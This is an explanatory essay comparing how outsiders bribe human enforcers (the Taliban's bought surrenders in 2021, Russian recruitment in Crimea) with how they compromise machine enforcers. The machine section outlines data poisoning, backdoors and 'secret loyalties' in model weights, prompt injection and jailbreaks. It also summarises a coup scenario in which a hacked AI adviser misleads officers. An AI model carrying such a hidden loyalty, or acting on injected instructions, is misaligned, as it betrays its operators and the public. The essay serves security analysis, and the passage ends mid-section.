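# Bribing and recruiting human enforcers compared with compromising machine enforcers

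## What it means to turn an enforcer

Turning an enforcer means getting a person or machine that works for a ruler to stand aside, pass information or act for an outsider. An enforcer uses or directs force, arrest or surveillance on the ruler's behalf, such as a soldier, a police officer, an armed drone or a network of street cameras. The ruler is the person or government that commands the enforcers, by law or in practice. An outsider is anyone outside the chain of command who tries to influence the enforcers, such as a rebel group, a foreign state, a criminal group or a company that sells the ruler weapons.

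Rulers need other people to staff checkpoints and fire weapons, and those people have debts, relatives, grudges and opinions about who will win. Economists call the general difficulty a principal–agent problem, in which the person who gives an order cannot watch everything that the person carrying it out does, and the two may want different things. Rulers use pay, informers and punishment to keep enforcers obedient. Outsiders try to turn them by offering money, recruiting them and promising them safety.

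A machine enforcer is a weapon, surveillance system or AI agent that does an enforcer's work under software control. An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Unlike a human enforcer, a machine has no debts or relatives that an outsider could use as leverage. But people wrote its software and collected the data it learned from, and an outsider who can alter either can turn the machine without a bribe.

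### What an outsider can gain

Many outsiders need a garrison commander only to keep his troops in barracks on the right night. Standing aside demands little of a person, who can plead confusion afterwards and may never have to meet the outsider again. The equivalent in a machine is a failure to fire, detect something or navigate. Jamming causes such failures in drones. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO*, explains that radio noise overwhelms the receiver until the drone can no longer fix its position. An accident in 1991 shows how useful a machine's failure could be to an outsider. A software error in the timing system of an American Patriot missile battery kept it from intercepting an incoming Scud, and 28 American soldiers died at Dhahran, according to CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank. An outsider who could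 cause the same fault on a chosen day would get the same result as by bribing an air-defence crew to stand aside.

Informing takes longer, because a human informer stays at his post and keeps reporting, and he is useful only while nobody suspects him. Israel used Tehran's traffic cameras in a similar way. The cameras count as machine enforcers because they reportedly helped Iran's authorities identify and pursue protesters. Berman (2026), in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*, relays the Financial Times's report that Israel gained access years in advance and that one camera happened to show where the bodyguards of Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, parked their cars. Israeli intelligence used the footage to work out where the guards lived, when they worked and which officials they protected. This information helped Israel locate Khamenei at a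 meeting on 28 February 2026, where an Israeli air strike killed him.

The CIA also had a human source in this operation. The people who described the operation gave no details of the source's role, so it is unclear from published accounts whether the machines alone would have been enough. On the day of the strike, Israel and the United States also disrupted mobile phone service on the street so that anyone calling to warn the bodyguards would get a busy signal. Keeping a warning from loyal guards helps an attacker as much as bribing them would.

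Gaining access to cameras was an old technique by then, but the ability to search what they recorded was newer. The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026) describes software that lets an analyst type in a behaviour, such as two men handing over a bag, and find it in thousands of hours of video. Iran had hacked Israeli cameras too, but gained little because it could not process all the images. Israel went on to use several kinds of footage, including from the Iranian state's own cameras, along with car registration numbers, to identify checkpoints run by the Basij, a paramilitary force that Iran's government uses for internal security, even after many members stopped wearing their distinctive jackets. In response, Russia's security services shut down parts of the camera system that protects Vladimir Putin until engineers had tried to isolate it from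 the internet, and the director of the FSB, the domestic security service, warned his regional chiefs about software "backdoors" in Tehran's cameras.

An enforcer can also act for the outsider, as when a soldier opens the gate or fires on his own side. Lithuania's government accuses Russia of turning Ukrainian strike drones in this way. Transmitters in Kaliningrad broadcast fake satellite signals, which the drone's receiver treats as genuine, so the drone flies off the path its operator chose. Livingstone reports that Lithuania counted 36 such transmitters in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025. One stray drone hit a Latvian oil depot on 7 May, and twelve days later a Romanian fighter jet shot down another over Estonia.

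It is less clear how far this counts as acting for Russia. Reuters' *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026) reports that Kyiv and the Baltic governments have in most cases confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and blamed Russia for the detour. *Breaches of European airspace put NATO on high alert* (Babalola, 2026) reports a stronger accusation, that Moscow takes control of the drones and redirects them. A drone that loses its course and happens to come down in Latvia has only stopped serving Ukraine, but if Russia steered it there, it has done something for Russia. There is much better public evidence that the drones lost their course than there is about who chose where they went.

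None of the machines in these cases decided to change sides. "Turning" refers to the result for the outsider, which can be the same whether a guard accepts money or a receiver accepts a false signal. Nobody has to persuade the machine, and it will not have second thoughts or report the approach to a superior. CNAS also separates adversarial compromise from misalignment, in which a system pursues objectives its makers did not intend, without interference from an adversary. Only compromise counts as turning, but a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, so a ruler whose drones misbehave may not know whether an adversary is responsible.

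### The routes into a machine

A machine enforcer passes through several stages between its making and its use, and each gives an outsider a different way in.

To build a model that recognises targets, engineers collect images, label them and train the model on them. Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in that collection. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* describes techniques including label flipping, in which the attacker mislabels images, for example marking a tank as a lorry, and clean-label attacks, in which the labels are correct but the attacker has altered the images too subtly for a reviewer to notice. A surveillance model trained on poisoned terrain data might then misread the ground. This method suits a patient outsider with some access to the people who supply the data, and it never requires going near the weapon.

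Training turns the data into model weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. There can be trillions of them, and engineers cannot read them as they would ordinary program code, so behaviour hidden in them is hard to find. Someone with access to the training process or the stored file could leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model or program shows only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. For example, a drone might ignore any vehicle with a certain painted mark. A secret loyalty is a broader, trained tendency to advance one actor's interests while hiding this from the model's developers and users. Researchers have trained backdoored models that passed standard safety tests, but building one in a laboratory is much easier than placing one in an army's drones.

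Machines in service need software updates. To keep out forgeries, the maker signs each update with a secret number called a signing key, and the machines install only updates with a valid signature. Anyone who holds the key, or has power over the person who does, can get the machines to install altered software. Machines that run the same model or receive the same updates form a fleet, and one bad update can reach the whole fleet.

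Many machines also depend on their supplier from day to day for maps, satellite links, cloud computing or repair codes. A supplier that controls these services can limit them or cut them off without breaking into anything, and its contract may even allow it to do so.

Finally, because the machine acts on what it senses, an outsider can compromise it without access to its software. An adversarial input is an object, image or signal designed to make an AI system misread what it senses. The false signals over the Baltic are similar, but they fool ordinary navigation receivers and would work on a drone with no AI. Agents built on language models have further weaknesses of this sort. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a captured document, so that the agent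 follows them as if they came from its user.

Knowledge of the software still helps at this last stage, because anyone who knows which objects a drone is programmed to recognize has a head start in building decoys. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreck of a Russian drone that had killed three people and found its object-recognition code unencrypted and readable.

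Poisoning a model's data or altering its weights takes long preparation but can affect every copy of the model, whereas a spoofing transmitter works at once but only on machines within range. A ruler may be able to undo a bad update by returning the system to an earlier version believed to be clean, but this doesn't stop a transmitter or remove poison that entered the data before the oldest saved version.

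### The claim that machines free a ruler from supporters

If people are the weak point, a ruler might try to do without them. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines this possibility in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators today rely on soldiers for force, civil servants for administration and a workforce for revenue. This spreads power through society because each group can refuse to cooperate. Would-be coup leaders also have to persuade soldiers to join them. Advanced AI could remove this dependence. Robots and drones that fully replace soldiers could obey one person or a small group, and human reluctance to carry out illegal orders, which Forethought calls a crucial check on power throughout history, would disappear.

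Forethought expects pressure to make military AI follow the law, so it does not expect such obedience by default. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which provides a respectable reason to demand obedience. A war scare could also lead a government to deploy the machines before anyone settles what they should do when the law and the commander disagree. The whole army would not have to consist of machines, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

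The argument that a ruler could do without willing soldiers, which Forethought published in April 2025, assumes AI far more capable than the systems of that time and fully autonomous weapons in wide military use. Neither condition held then. The argument makes a good case if both are met, but the ruler still might not be safe, because whoever controls the machines' software controls the machines, and that may be someone other than the ruler.

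Much of the case for this reply comes from the same Forethought report, which describes military systems that are secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, most likely an executive at the company that developed the AI, though possibly a foreign adversary. The report also describes an attacker hacking many systems at once. If a single developer's AI designs most of a country's military systems and reuses the same software to save time, a few flaws could let an attacker into most of them, though this sounds implausible for a varied arsenal. Forethought therefore advises governments to buy military AI from several independent providers and to let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A ruler who wanted machines for their undivided obedience would have reason to resist that limit on one person's control.

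In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be hard to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent AI system unnoticed, because the work would take too many skilled people. It expected fewer people to be needed as AI took over AI research, and it was unsure whether detection would keep up.

### How far armed forces relied on AI in late 2026

By late 2026, AI advised commanders on a large scale but far more rarely used force without a human decision. These cases should be treated separately because an outsider who turns an AI adviser still needs a person to accept its bad advice.

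In the war with Iran, the American military reportedly used AI to generate hundreds of target recommendations, rank them and assess whether strikes would be legal. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, identifies one of the systems as Maven, which searches satellite images, drone footage and social media and incorporates Anthropic's language model Claude. Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar tools, according to *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026), and Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. Systems that support planning usually have no authority to carry out decisions. CNAS sees growing pressure to relax that restriction, and the Pentagon called for an "AI-first" force in its January 2026 strategy.

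Human approval may be a weaker barrier than it looks. *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (Watson, 2026) describes a commander who keeps formal authority while algorithms determine which information is visible and which targets come first. IAPS's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* warns of misidentified targets and unintended escalation even where a human remains formally in control. Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). In one of Forethought's scenarios, which requires no robots, plotters hack the AI system that most officers consult, and it tells all of them at the same moment that a coup has already won the army's support.

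Machines that use force are common in Ukraine, but most of the large figures reported for them include machines that are not fully autonomous. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said drones carried out 95% of battlefield strikes, according to Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. That figure includes all drones, even those a person flies by remote control. AI more often takes over near the end of the flight, when terminal guidance software steers the drone into its target after jamming has cut the operator's link. The newsletter Trench Art dates the large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 on small quadcopters and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes an interceptor that destroyed a Russian attack drone in a combat trial, where 95% of the engagement was automated and the operator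 had to click once.

Some systems can go further. The Hornet's optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, and a defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornet munitions in about three months. That figure doesn't establish how often the Hornet engaged targets without a person's approval. The Russian drone whose code investigators could read reportedly chose its own target. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports an unconfirmed claim that Ukrainian drones killed soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024. An earlier survey, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration. No treaty prohibits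 such systems. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounts how a conference in Geneva in November 2026 failed to open negotiations on legal rules for AI weapons.

None of this amounts to the army of robots that Forethought's argument requires. Rulers still need soldiers, and outsiders can still bribe those soldiers. But software now does enough of the work that corruptibility, meaning how readily outsiders can turn a ruler's enforcers, no longer depends on people alone. Corruptibility may fall as machines take over, or it may become concentrated in fewer points, each far more valuable to whoever reaches it. A stolen signing key might give an outsider control of every checkpoint that runs the same software, whereas bribing a sergeant gives control of only one. But few outsiders could steal such a key, and a ruler can guard a handful of keys more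 closely than a hundred thousand soldiers.

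## Bought and negotiated surrenders in Afghanistan, 2021

An outsider who bribes a sergeant gains a single checkpoint, but can take a country by repeating the deal often enough. The Taliban, an Islamist movement that had fought Afghanistan's American-backed government for almost twenty years, relied heavily on such deals in 2020 and 2021. The government collapsed on 15 August 2021, when President Ashraf Ghani fled and the Taliban entered Kabul. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by SIGAR, the American government's watchdog for spending in Afghanistan, says that six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved by then. The United States had spent nearly $90 billion on the army and police over two decades.

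The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen Afghan officers, police and soldiers about the collapse for an account carried by the Press Herald. The Taliban began making the deals in villages in early 2020, with some of the government's lowest-ranking officials. Afghan officials often called them ceasefires, but an Afghan officer and an American official said the Taliban were offering money in exchange for weapons. Over the next year and a half, the meetings moved up to the districts and then to the provincial capitals.

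### From village elders to provincial capitals

The government had scattered its forces across thousands of checkpoints and small outposts to show that it held the countryside. The posts were too far apart to help one another and depended on supplies from the centre. The Taliban cut the roads to a post and waited for food and ammunition to run low. Then officials from the Taliban's Invitation and Guidance Committees telephoned the commander, and sometimes his family, and offered to spare the men if they gave up the post and its weapons. Other armies have made such offers by leaflet and hotline, but the Taliban could also send someone the garrison knew.

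In May 2021 the Taliban besieged seven outposts in Laghman, a province in eastern Afghanistan, and enlisted village elders to negotiate the posts' surrender. According to *Taliban force growing number of Afghanistan forces to surrender*, a New York Times report published in The Irish Times, different elders negotiated with the commander of each post and told him that no reinforcements were coming. They gave only a spoken promise that the Taliban would not kill anyone who surrendered. After ten days of talks, all seven posts had surrendered. At least 120 soldiers and police handed over their weapons and equipment and got safe passage to the provincial centre, which the government still held.

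The terms varied, but in several cases the committees gave each man about $130 and civilian clothes and sent him home. They first filmed the men promising not to rejoin the security forces, wrote down their phone numbers and the names of their relatives, and threatened to kill anyone who went back. They had reason to, since Laghman's governor said that 60 of the police officers who had surrendered were ready to help him retake the seven outposts, which he expected to have back within a month. A few hours after he spoke, a nearby district centre surrendered without resistance.

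Local truces helped the Taliban concentrate their forces. On 17 May elders arranged a 30-day ceasefire in Alingar, a heavily contested district of Laghman. The Taliban moved men from there to neighbouring Alishing, where five outposts surrendered within days, and by 21 May they were attacking in Alingar again. Between the start of May and the time of the report, at least 26 outposts and bases in four provinces surrendered after negotiations, along with four district centres.

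By August the Taliban were making the same kind of deal for whole cities. In Kunduz, tribal elders mediated for days before the government's forces gave up their last base. In Herat, the governor, the top Interior Ministry and intelligence officials, and hundreds of troops resigned after a single night of talks. The governor of Ghazni left under Taliban protection, and the government arrested him on his way to Kabul. Deals at this level were worth far more to the Taliban because a senior official could bring his subordinates with him or leave them without a leader.

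### The price of one defector

The sums in these deals were small for men risking prison or death, but a simple calculation shows why they could be enough.

A policeman in a besieged post must decide whether to stay or accept the Taliban's offer. If he stays, he receives his pay, *w*. He believes the government will survive with probability π, and if it does, he will also receive future rewards worth *R*, such as later salary, promotion and a pension. But he may be killed or maimed in the fighting. If the chance of that is *d* and the loss to him would be *L*, his expected loss is *dL*. Staying is therefore worth *w* + π*R* − *dL*.

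If he defects, he receives the bribe, *B*. A government that survives may catch him, with chance *q*, and impose a punishment that costs him *F*. A government that has fallen can't punish him at all, so his expected punishment is π*qF* and defecting is worth *B* − π*qF*. He gains by switching if

*B* > *w* + π(*R* + *qF*) − *dL*.

The right-hand side is his price. With invented figures, in thousands of dollars, of *w* = 1, *R* = 20, *qF* = 10 and *dL* = 9, the price is 30π − 8. At π = 0.9, when he is fairly sure the government will last, it takes $19,000 to turn him. At π = 0.3 it takes $1,000. At π = 0.2 the price is −$2,000, which means he would give something up to get out, as the Laghman garrisons did when they surrendered their weapons in return for their lives.

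The table adds two changes that an outsider or a negligent ruler could cause. In the first, the policeman's pay doesn't arrive, so *w* is zero. In the second, he is paid, but a siege raises his expected loss from fighting on, from 9 to 18.

| Chance the government survives (π) | Price in the basic example | Price if his pay doesn't arrive | Price under siege |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 18 | 10 |
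| 0.6 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | −8 |
| 0.2 | −2 | −3 | −11 |

A policeman under siege who still thinks the government has a 60% chance of surviving will leave his post for a little over $1,000. Cutting the road to the post lowers his price more than any cash offer from the Taliban could.

Accounts from Afghanistan fit most of these terms. Some police in the Laghman outposts had gone five months without pay, and officers on the front line in Kandahar told the Washington Post that they had gone six to nine months. Unpaid wages remove *w* and probably lower *R* too, since an officer who has gone nine months without pay has little reason to count on a pension.

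The chance of punishment also fell. One police officer told the Post that once the Americans were leaving, nobody feared being caught for corruption. Major Imam Shah Zafari, a district police chief in Wardak, surrendered his command centre in May after more than ten calls from the Taliban. The Taliban gave him a ride home to Kabul. A committee member then called to assure him that the government would not imprison him, because the Taliban had enough influence inside it to get him released. Whether or not it was true, this assurance lowered the *q* that Zafari had to consider.

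The formula leaves out the danger of surrendering. A soldier who expects the Taliban to shoot him after he lays down his rifle will want a larger bribe, perhaps larger than anyone could realistically offer. The elders' guarantee of safety therefore mattered a great deal, but it did not always hold. SIGAR found that the Taliban left some surrendered men alone and later targeted others. Special forces soldiers trusted the guarantee least. As the Taliban arrived at a border crossing in Kandahar, a commander ordered the special forces unit guarding it not to fire. The border police surrendered at once. The special forces believed the Taliban would kill them if they did the same, so they put down their weapons, changed into civilian clothes and fled.

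The Afghan surrenders also show that bribery can't always be analyzed as a separate deal with each man. A commander can surrender a post that his men would have defended, so an outsider may need to pay only the commander. Continuing to fight then becomes a worse option for each man, because the people beside him have stopped.

The recorded payments are near the low end of the range in the example. The New York Times reported $130, and a police commander in Kandahar recalled an offer of $150 to anyone who would surrender and join the Taliban. SIGAR heard of an offer of 5,000 afghanis, roughly $60, for travel expenses. The example's figures are invented, so they don't show what any Afghan believed about the government's chances, but sums this small would not have won over many men who expected to draw a salary for the next ten years. An Afghan special forces officer told the Post that some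 of those who first met the Taliban just wanted the money, while others saw the American withdrawal as a sign that the Taliban would win and wanted to be on the winning side.

### Why each surrender made the next one cheaper

A policeman's estimate of π depends partly on what other policemen do. When a neighbouring post surrenders, the government's chances get worse because it has fewer men and the Taliban have more weapons. He also learns that other people, who may know something he doesn't, have stopped expecting the government to win.

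Suppose a hundred commanders each have the price in the basic example, π starts at 0.9, and each surrender lowers π by 0.01. The first commander costs $19,000, and each later one costs $300 less than the last. After 64 surrenders the price drops below zero, and the remaining 36 commanders leave without a bribe. The outsider pays about $611,000 in total, compared with $1.9 million if every commander received the first one's price. Even this lower total assumes that commanders consider only past surrenders. If they foresee later ones, their prices fall sooner, and if they all expect the rest to leave, the government can collapse with hardly any bribes.

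A former senior Afghan official described such a chain to SIGAR. The Taliban told local forces that the Americans had already agreed to hand over their territory, and offered forgiveness and the 5,000 afghanis. Police who had gone months without pay left their posts. The soldiers nearby assumed that the police had made a deal and that the Taliban would kill whoever stayed, so they fled too. The police's departure lowered the soldiers' estimate of π and raised their *d*, so the soldiers left without being paid.

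The claim about a secret American agreement was false, according to SIGAR, but it could lower π just as effectively as a true claim. News of actual surrenders travelled quickly because the Taliban filmed them and posted pictures of captured police headquarters and weapons online. In the border town of Spin Boldak, some policemen started fighting because they had not heard about a deal. The Taliban told them through loudspeakers that their commanders had already surrendered. Some outpost commanders in Laghman tried to protect themselves by refusing to talk to elders or negotiators.

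Surrenders by senior people had a particularly strong effect. After Abdul Rahman Rahman, a senior Interior Ministry official, surrendered in Herat, an officer of the same ministry in Kabul asked the Post what a small person like himself should do.

Lehmann and Zhukov (2017) found statistical evidence that surrender spreads in this way. *Until the Bitter End* covers 597 battles in wars between states from 1939 to 2011, in which soldiers surrendered in larger numbers when others in their army had recently done so. In a simulation of an average summer battle of the Second World War, the expected number of Soviet troops surrendering rose from about 69,000 to about 297,000 when the number of recent Soviet prisoners was raised from zero to 300,000. Troops also surrendered more after senior officers had done so, which Lehmann and Zhukov take as a sign that commanders' threats of punishment had lost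 credibility.

Lehmann and Zhukov also found that surrender spread much more strongly when the enemy had ratified the Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners of war, and they could not detect any spread when it had not. That fits the idea that soldiers weigh how the enemy will treat them, and in Afghanistan the elders' word may have served the same purpose as a treaty. But heavy losses in earlier battles did not predict surrender, so danger alone may matter less than the formula's *dL* term implies. Afghanistan also differed because it was a civil war, in which fighters often had relatives on the other side and could reach the enemy by phone. That would make surrender easier to arrange than in most of the battles Lehmann and Zhukov studied.

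### Causes other than bribery

The deals do not explain why Afghan forces were already in such a weak position. SIGAR lists the Taliban's skill at exploiting weaknesses, which includes the negotiated surrenders, as only one of six short-term causes of the collapse. The others are the American decision to withdraw, reduced American military support, the Afghan forces' failure to become self-sustaining, Ghani's frequent changes of commanders, and the lack of a national security plan.

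SIGAR ranks the US withdrawal as the main cause of the collapse. In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha to remove all its troops and contractors. The Afghan government took no part in the negotiations. General Sami Sadat, who commanded the army's 215th Corps, told SIGAR that the average soldier then switched to "survival mode" and became open to other offers. But a withdrawal doesn't always bring down a government this quickly. Thomas Barfield, a scholar of Afghanistan, pointed out to SIGAR that Mohammad Najibullah's government lasted for years after the Soviet army left, which he credited to Najibullah's leadership.

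The loss of American air power and maintenance had more direct effects. The United States carried out 7,423 air strikes in 2019 but cut back sharply after the Doha agreement. The Afghan air force then had to attack the Taliban, evacuate the wounded and carry supplies to posts that trucks could no longer reach. Three-quarters of the contractors who maintained its aircraft left between April and June 2021. A helicopter the contractors could have repaired within a day now had to go to Dubai for weeks or months. In Ghazni province, a resident recalled soldiers drinking rainwater after a week under siege, and they held out for only an hour and a half when the attack came. A garrison in that condition might well surrender whether or not anyone offered it money, so the posts the Taliban bought are hard to distinguish from those they had already beaten.

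American officials had urged Ghani for years to abandon the most exposed checkpoints and defend the cities and other important ground. The formula shows why he faced a dilemma. Pulling back would have reduced the danger to each man, but some Afghan leaders feared that giving up territory would make the government look weak and set off a collapse. Ghani kept most of the checkpoints until the government could no longer supply them. By then, surrenders at the checkpoints were also making the government look weak.

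He also replaced many of the people who might have held the forces together. The Interior Ministry, which ran the police, replaced or reshuffled 35 of its 68 highest-ranking officials between March and June 2021, according to *What Went Wrong* (Sharan, 2022), a study based on more than 40 interviews in Kabul that May and June. In 2020 the government had already replaced about 100 of the country's 364 district police chiefs, often with special forces commanders or intelligence officials. The stated aim was to break up corrupt networks, and some of the men replaced may have been corrupt. But most of the old chiefs had long-standing ties to the people they policed, while several officials complained that the new ones lacked local support. A chief without such ties would have struggled to compete for the loyalty of village elders who were carrying messages for the Taliban.

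Police defections in Uruzgan province were an earlier warning. After the province's police commander, Matiullah Khan, died in 2015, tribal elders asked Ghani to appoint Khan's brother. Ghani refused, and in the following months the police switched sides and nearly 200 posts fell to the Taliban. The officers' loyalty seems to have depended on who commanded them as well as on their pay.

Sharan argues that the reshuffles broke the chain of command and gave officers linked to Ghani's rivals less reason to defend the state. Many of his interviewees suspected Ghani of favouring his own ethnic group, the Pashtuns. Some thought he meant to hand the ministry to the Taliban, but Sharan found no real evidence of that. Half of the interviewees came from the ministry, where people were losing jobs to their rivals, so their accounts of Ghani's motives deserve some caution, though the turnover figures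 don't depend on those motives.

Many units fought hard, and some could not be bought. Wahidullah Zindani commanded nine men in a Laghman outpost near three others that had surrendered. A Taliban commander kept telephoning him, and Zindani told him he would not give up. One of his officers wanted revenge for two brothers whom the Taliban had killed, a motive the formula does not include. Four days after Zindani spoke to reporters, the Taliban overran the post, killed one officer and captured Zindani and others. In June the Taliban surrounded and killed about two dozen special forces soldiers in Faryab province. The 215th Corps kept fighting in Helmand for two days after Ghani fled, until it received orders to stop. The Intercept (2023) notes that tens of thousands of Afghans died fighting the Taliban during the war, which contradicts the common claim that the army did not fight.

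It is still unclear how much each of these causes mattered. The Pentagon and the State Department denied SIGAR access to their staff and mostly declined its requests for information, and many of the Afghans it interviewed had reason to blame Washington or one another. Congress's inquiry, the Afghanistan War Commission, expects to deliver its final report in August 2027. On the present evidence, bribery seems to have been a cheap way to take posts that isolation and the expected American departure had already weakened. Bribing the same men in 2019, when they could still call for American air strikes, would probably have achieved much less.

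### Paying enforcers not to take bribes

The standard economic remedy for bribery is to give enforcers more to lose, an idea that goes back to *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974). The paper proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that anyone fired for taking a bribe would be worse off. The state could recover part of the cost by charging new recruits an entrance fee.

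Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out the model for economics students at MIT. An enforcer earns *w* and could earn *v* in another job. If he takes a bribe *b*, there is a chance *p* that his employer finds out, in which case he falls back to *v*. Otherwise he keeps both the bribe and his job. He does better by staying honest if

*w* − *v* ≥ *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The left-hand side is the extra pay his job gives him. If the employer catches half of all bribe-takers, this premium must at least equal the bribe. If it catches only one in ten, the premium must be at least nine times the bribe. Pay and detection can therefore partly substitute for each other, and a ruler who can't watch his police closely has to pay them more.

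Becker and Stigler were concerned with ordinary law enforcement, where the state will still exist next year. An enforcer who doubts this will discount his premium, because a fallen government can't pay it. If he expects to earn *v* elsewhere whoever wins, the premium is worth only π times its face value to him, and the condition becomes

*w* − *v* ≥ *b*(1 − *p*)/(*p*π).

The premium becomes unaffordable as the state weakens, which is when the ruler most needs it. If π is 0.9 and half of bribe-takers are caught, the premium must be about 1.1 times the bribe. If π falls to 0.2, it must be five times the bribe. Detection is also likely to get worse as the state weakens, and if the share caught also falls to one in ten, the premium must be 45 times the bribe.

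The earlier example gives the same result. Doubling a policeman's future rewards from $20,000 to $40,000 raises his price by $18,000 when π is 0.9, but by only $4,000 when π is 0.2. Cash paid today keeps its full value whatever happens to the government, so a ruler in trouble gets more loyalty from paying wages on time than from promising higher ones. But the money has to reach the men, and Afghanistan's payroll system could not keep out fictitious soldiers, whose wages a corrupt commander could pocket. Many Afghan troops had relied on the American presence to make their government pay them, and after the Doha agreement they could no longer count on that presence.

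## Foreign recruitment of officers before an invasion

The Taliban made many of their offers to men they had already surrounded. A foreign state planning an invasion can start recruiting officers years earlier, when an officer risks less by taking its money and may not know what it will eventually want from him.

The recruiter first looks for someone with useful access and a reason to cooperate. A common mnemonic for the reasons is MICE (money, ideology, compromise and ego). Davies applies it to Ukraine in *Counterintelligence and Escalation from Hybrid to Total War in the Russo-Ukrainian Conflict*. "Compromise" means holding something over a person, such as proof that he takes bribes. Old friendships and shared military service make the first approach easier. The recruit then stays in his job until his handler, the foreign officer who directs him, has a bigger task for him.

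Colonel Dmytro Koziura headed the anti-terrorist centre of the SBU, Ukraine's domestic security service. Prosecutors say the FSB recruited him for money in Vienna in 2018 and made him an "active" agent when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022 (Kyiv Independent, *Former SBU counter-terrorism chief sentenced to life in prison*). He reported the effects of missile strikes on Kyiv and the locations of SBU units. Kravchenko, in *He passed data to the FSB*, describes the secret flat, separate phone and router he used to reach his contact in Russia. The SBU arrested him in February 2025, and according to Nasha Niva (2026) he admitted working for the money.

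Russian services prefer to recruit a senior official and have him build a network of his own clients, instead of running every agent themselves. *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023), a report for the London think tank RUSI, traces this method to KGB manuals. A policeman who sells information to the official may think he is doing a small favour for another Ukrainian department. He charges little because he sees little risk, and he can't betray a foreign service he doesn't know he is working for.

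### Crimea in 2014

In February 2014, after months of protest, Ukraine's president Viktor Yanukovych fled Kyiv and took refuge in Russia. Within days, Russian soldiers in unmarked uniforms were taking over Ukrainian bases and ships in Crimea, where Russia already leased bases for its Black Sea Fleet. Almost none of the Ukrainian forces there resisted, and Russia annexed the peninsula in March.

Reuters' *Why Ukrainian forces gave up Crimea without a fight* (2017) draws on interviews with about a dozen people from both sides. Ihor Voronchenko, then a deputy commander of the Ukrainian navy, said that a Russian deputy defence minister, the commander of Russia's southern military district and Sergei Aksyonov, the head of Crimea's pro-Russian government, invited him to defect. They offered "posts, an apartment", and Aksyonov offered to make him Crimea's defence minister. The generals who came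 to persuade him argued that they all belonged to the same circle because they had served in the Soviet military, but Voronchenko refused to defect.

These offers had an advantage over the Taliban's $150. An Afghan officer who surrendered to the Taliban usually gave up his career, whereas a Ukrainian officer in Crimea who joined the Russian navy could keep his profession, his home and perhaps his rank. Russia didn't have to compensate him for losing his future salary and pension, since it could take over paying them.

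Some senior officers accepted. The navy's commander, Denis Berezovsky, defected with several of his top staff. His first deputy, Sergei Yeliseyev, quit instead of resisting and later became deputy chief of Russia's Baltic Fleet. According to the longer version of the Reuters report in the Taipei Times, Yeliseyev was born near Moscow and had served in the Russian Pacific Fleet, but the panel that gave him his Ukrainian post eight years earlier seemed to have become less cautious.

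Moscow also intercepted orders from Kyiv before they reached the garrisons, which let officers who wanted to stand aside do so without disobeying an order to fight. Some officers put up a show of resistance to avoid a court-martial. The failure extended beyond Crimea to the General Staff. A former chief of Ukraine's defence staff told Watling and colleagues that 11 Russian attack helicopters and eight transport aircraft entered Ukrainian airspace unharmed because the General Staff's leaders refused to give the order to fire.

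Ukraine's security service, the SBU, was in no condition to catch people Russia had recruited. According to Davies, it had cut back its work against Russian intelligence in Crimea under Yanukovych. When Yanukovych fled to Russia, the SBU's chief and four senior officers went too, and they reportedly stole or destroyed data on 22,000 officers and informants.

### How many changed sides, and why

Ukrainian officials have given different figures for the defections. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reports that Oleksandr Turchynov, the acting president at the time, said 90% of the SBU's staff in Crimea and 99% of the local police changed sides. Ilmi Umerov, a Crimean Tatar leader, put both figures at 100% and the figure for the military at 80%. His claim caused an outcry, and the member of parliament Dmytro Tymchuk asked the ministries for their counts. *Yezhov's infiltration model and the Russian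 Federation's seizure of Crimea* (Świerczek, 2024) collects the replies, which contain no figure for the police.

| Force | In Crimea on 1 March 2014 | Moved to mainland Ukraine | Share that did not move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | 13,468 | 3,991 | 70% |
| SBU | 1,619 | 217 | 87% |
| Border guards | 1,869 | 479 | 74% |
| Interior Ministry troops | 2,489 | 1,398 | 44% |

Świerczek counts everyone who did not move to the mainland as a traitor, but the ministries recorded who arrived there, not what the others did. The last column therefore includes both sailors who resigned and stayed with their families in Sevastopol and sailors who joined the Russian navy. The figures may also miss some defectors, since Świerczek suspects that a few officers went to the mainland, retired, and returned to serve Russia while drawing Ukrainian pensions.

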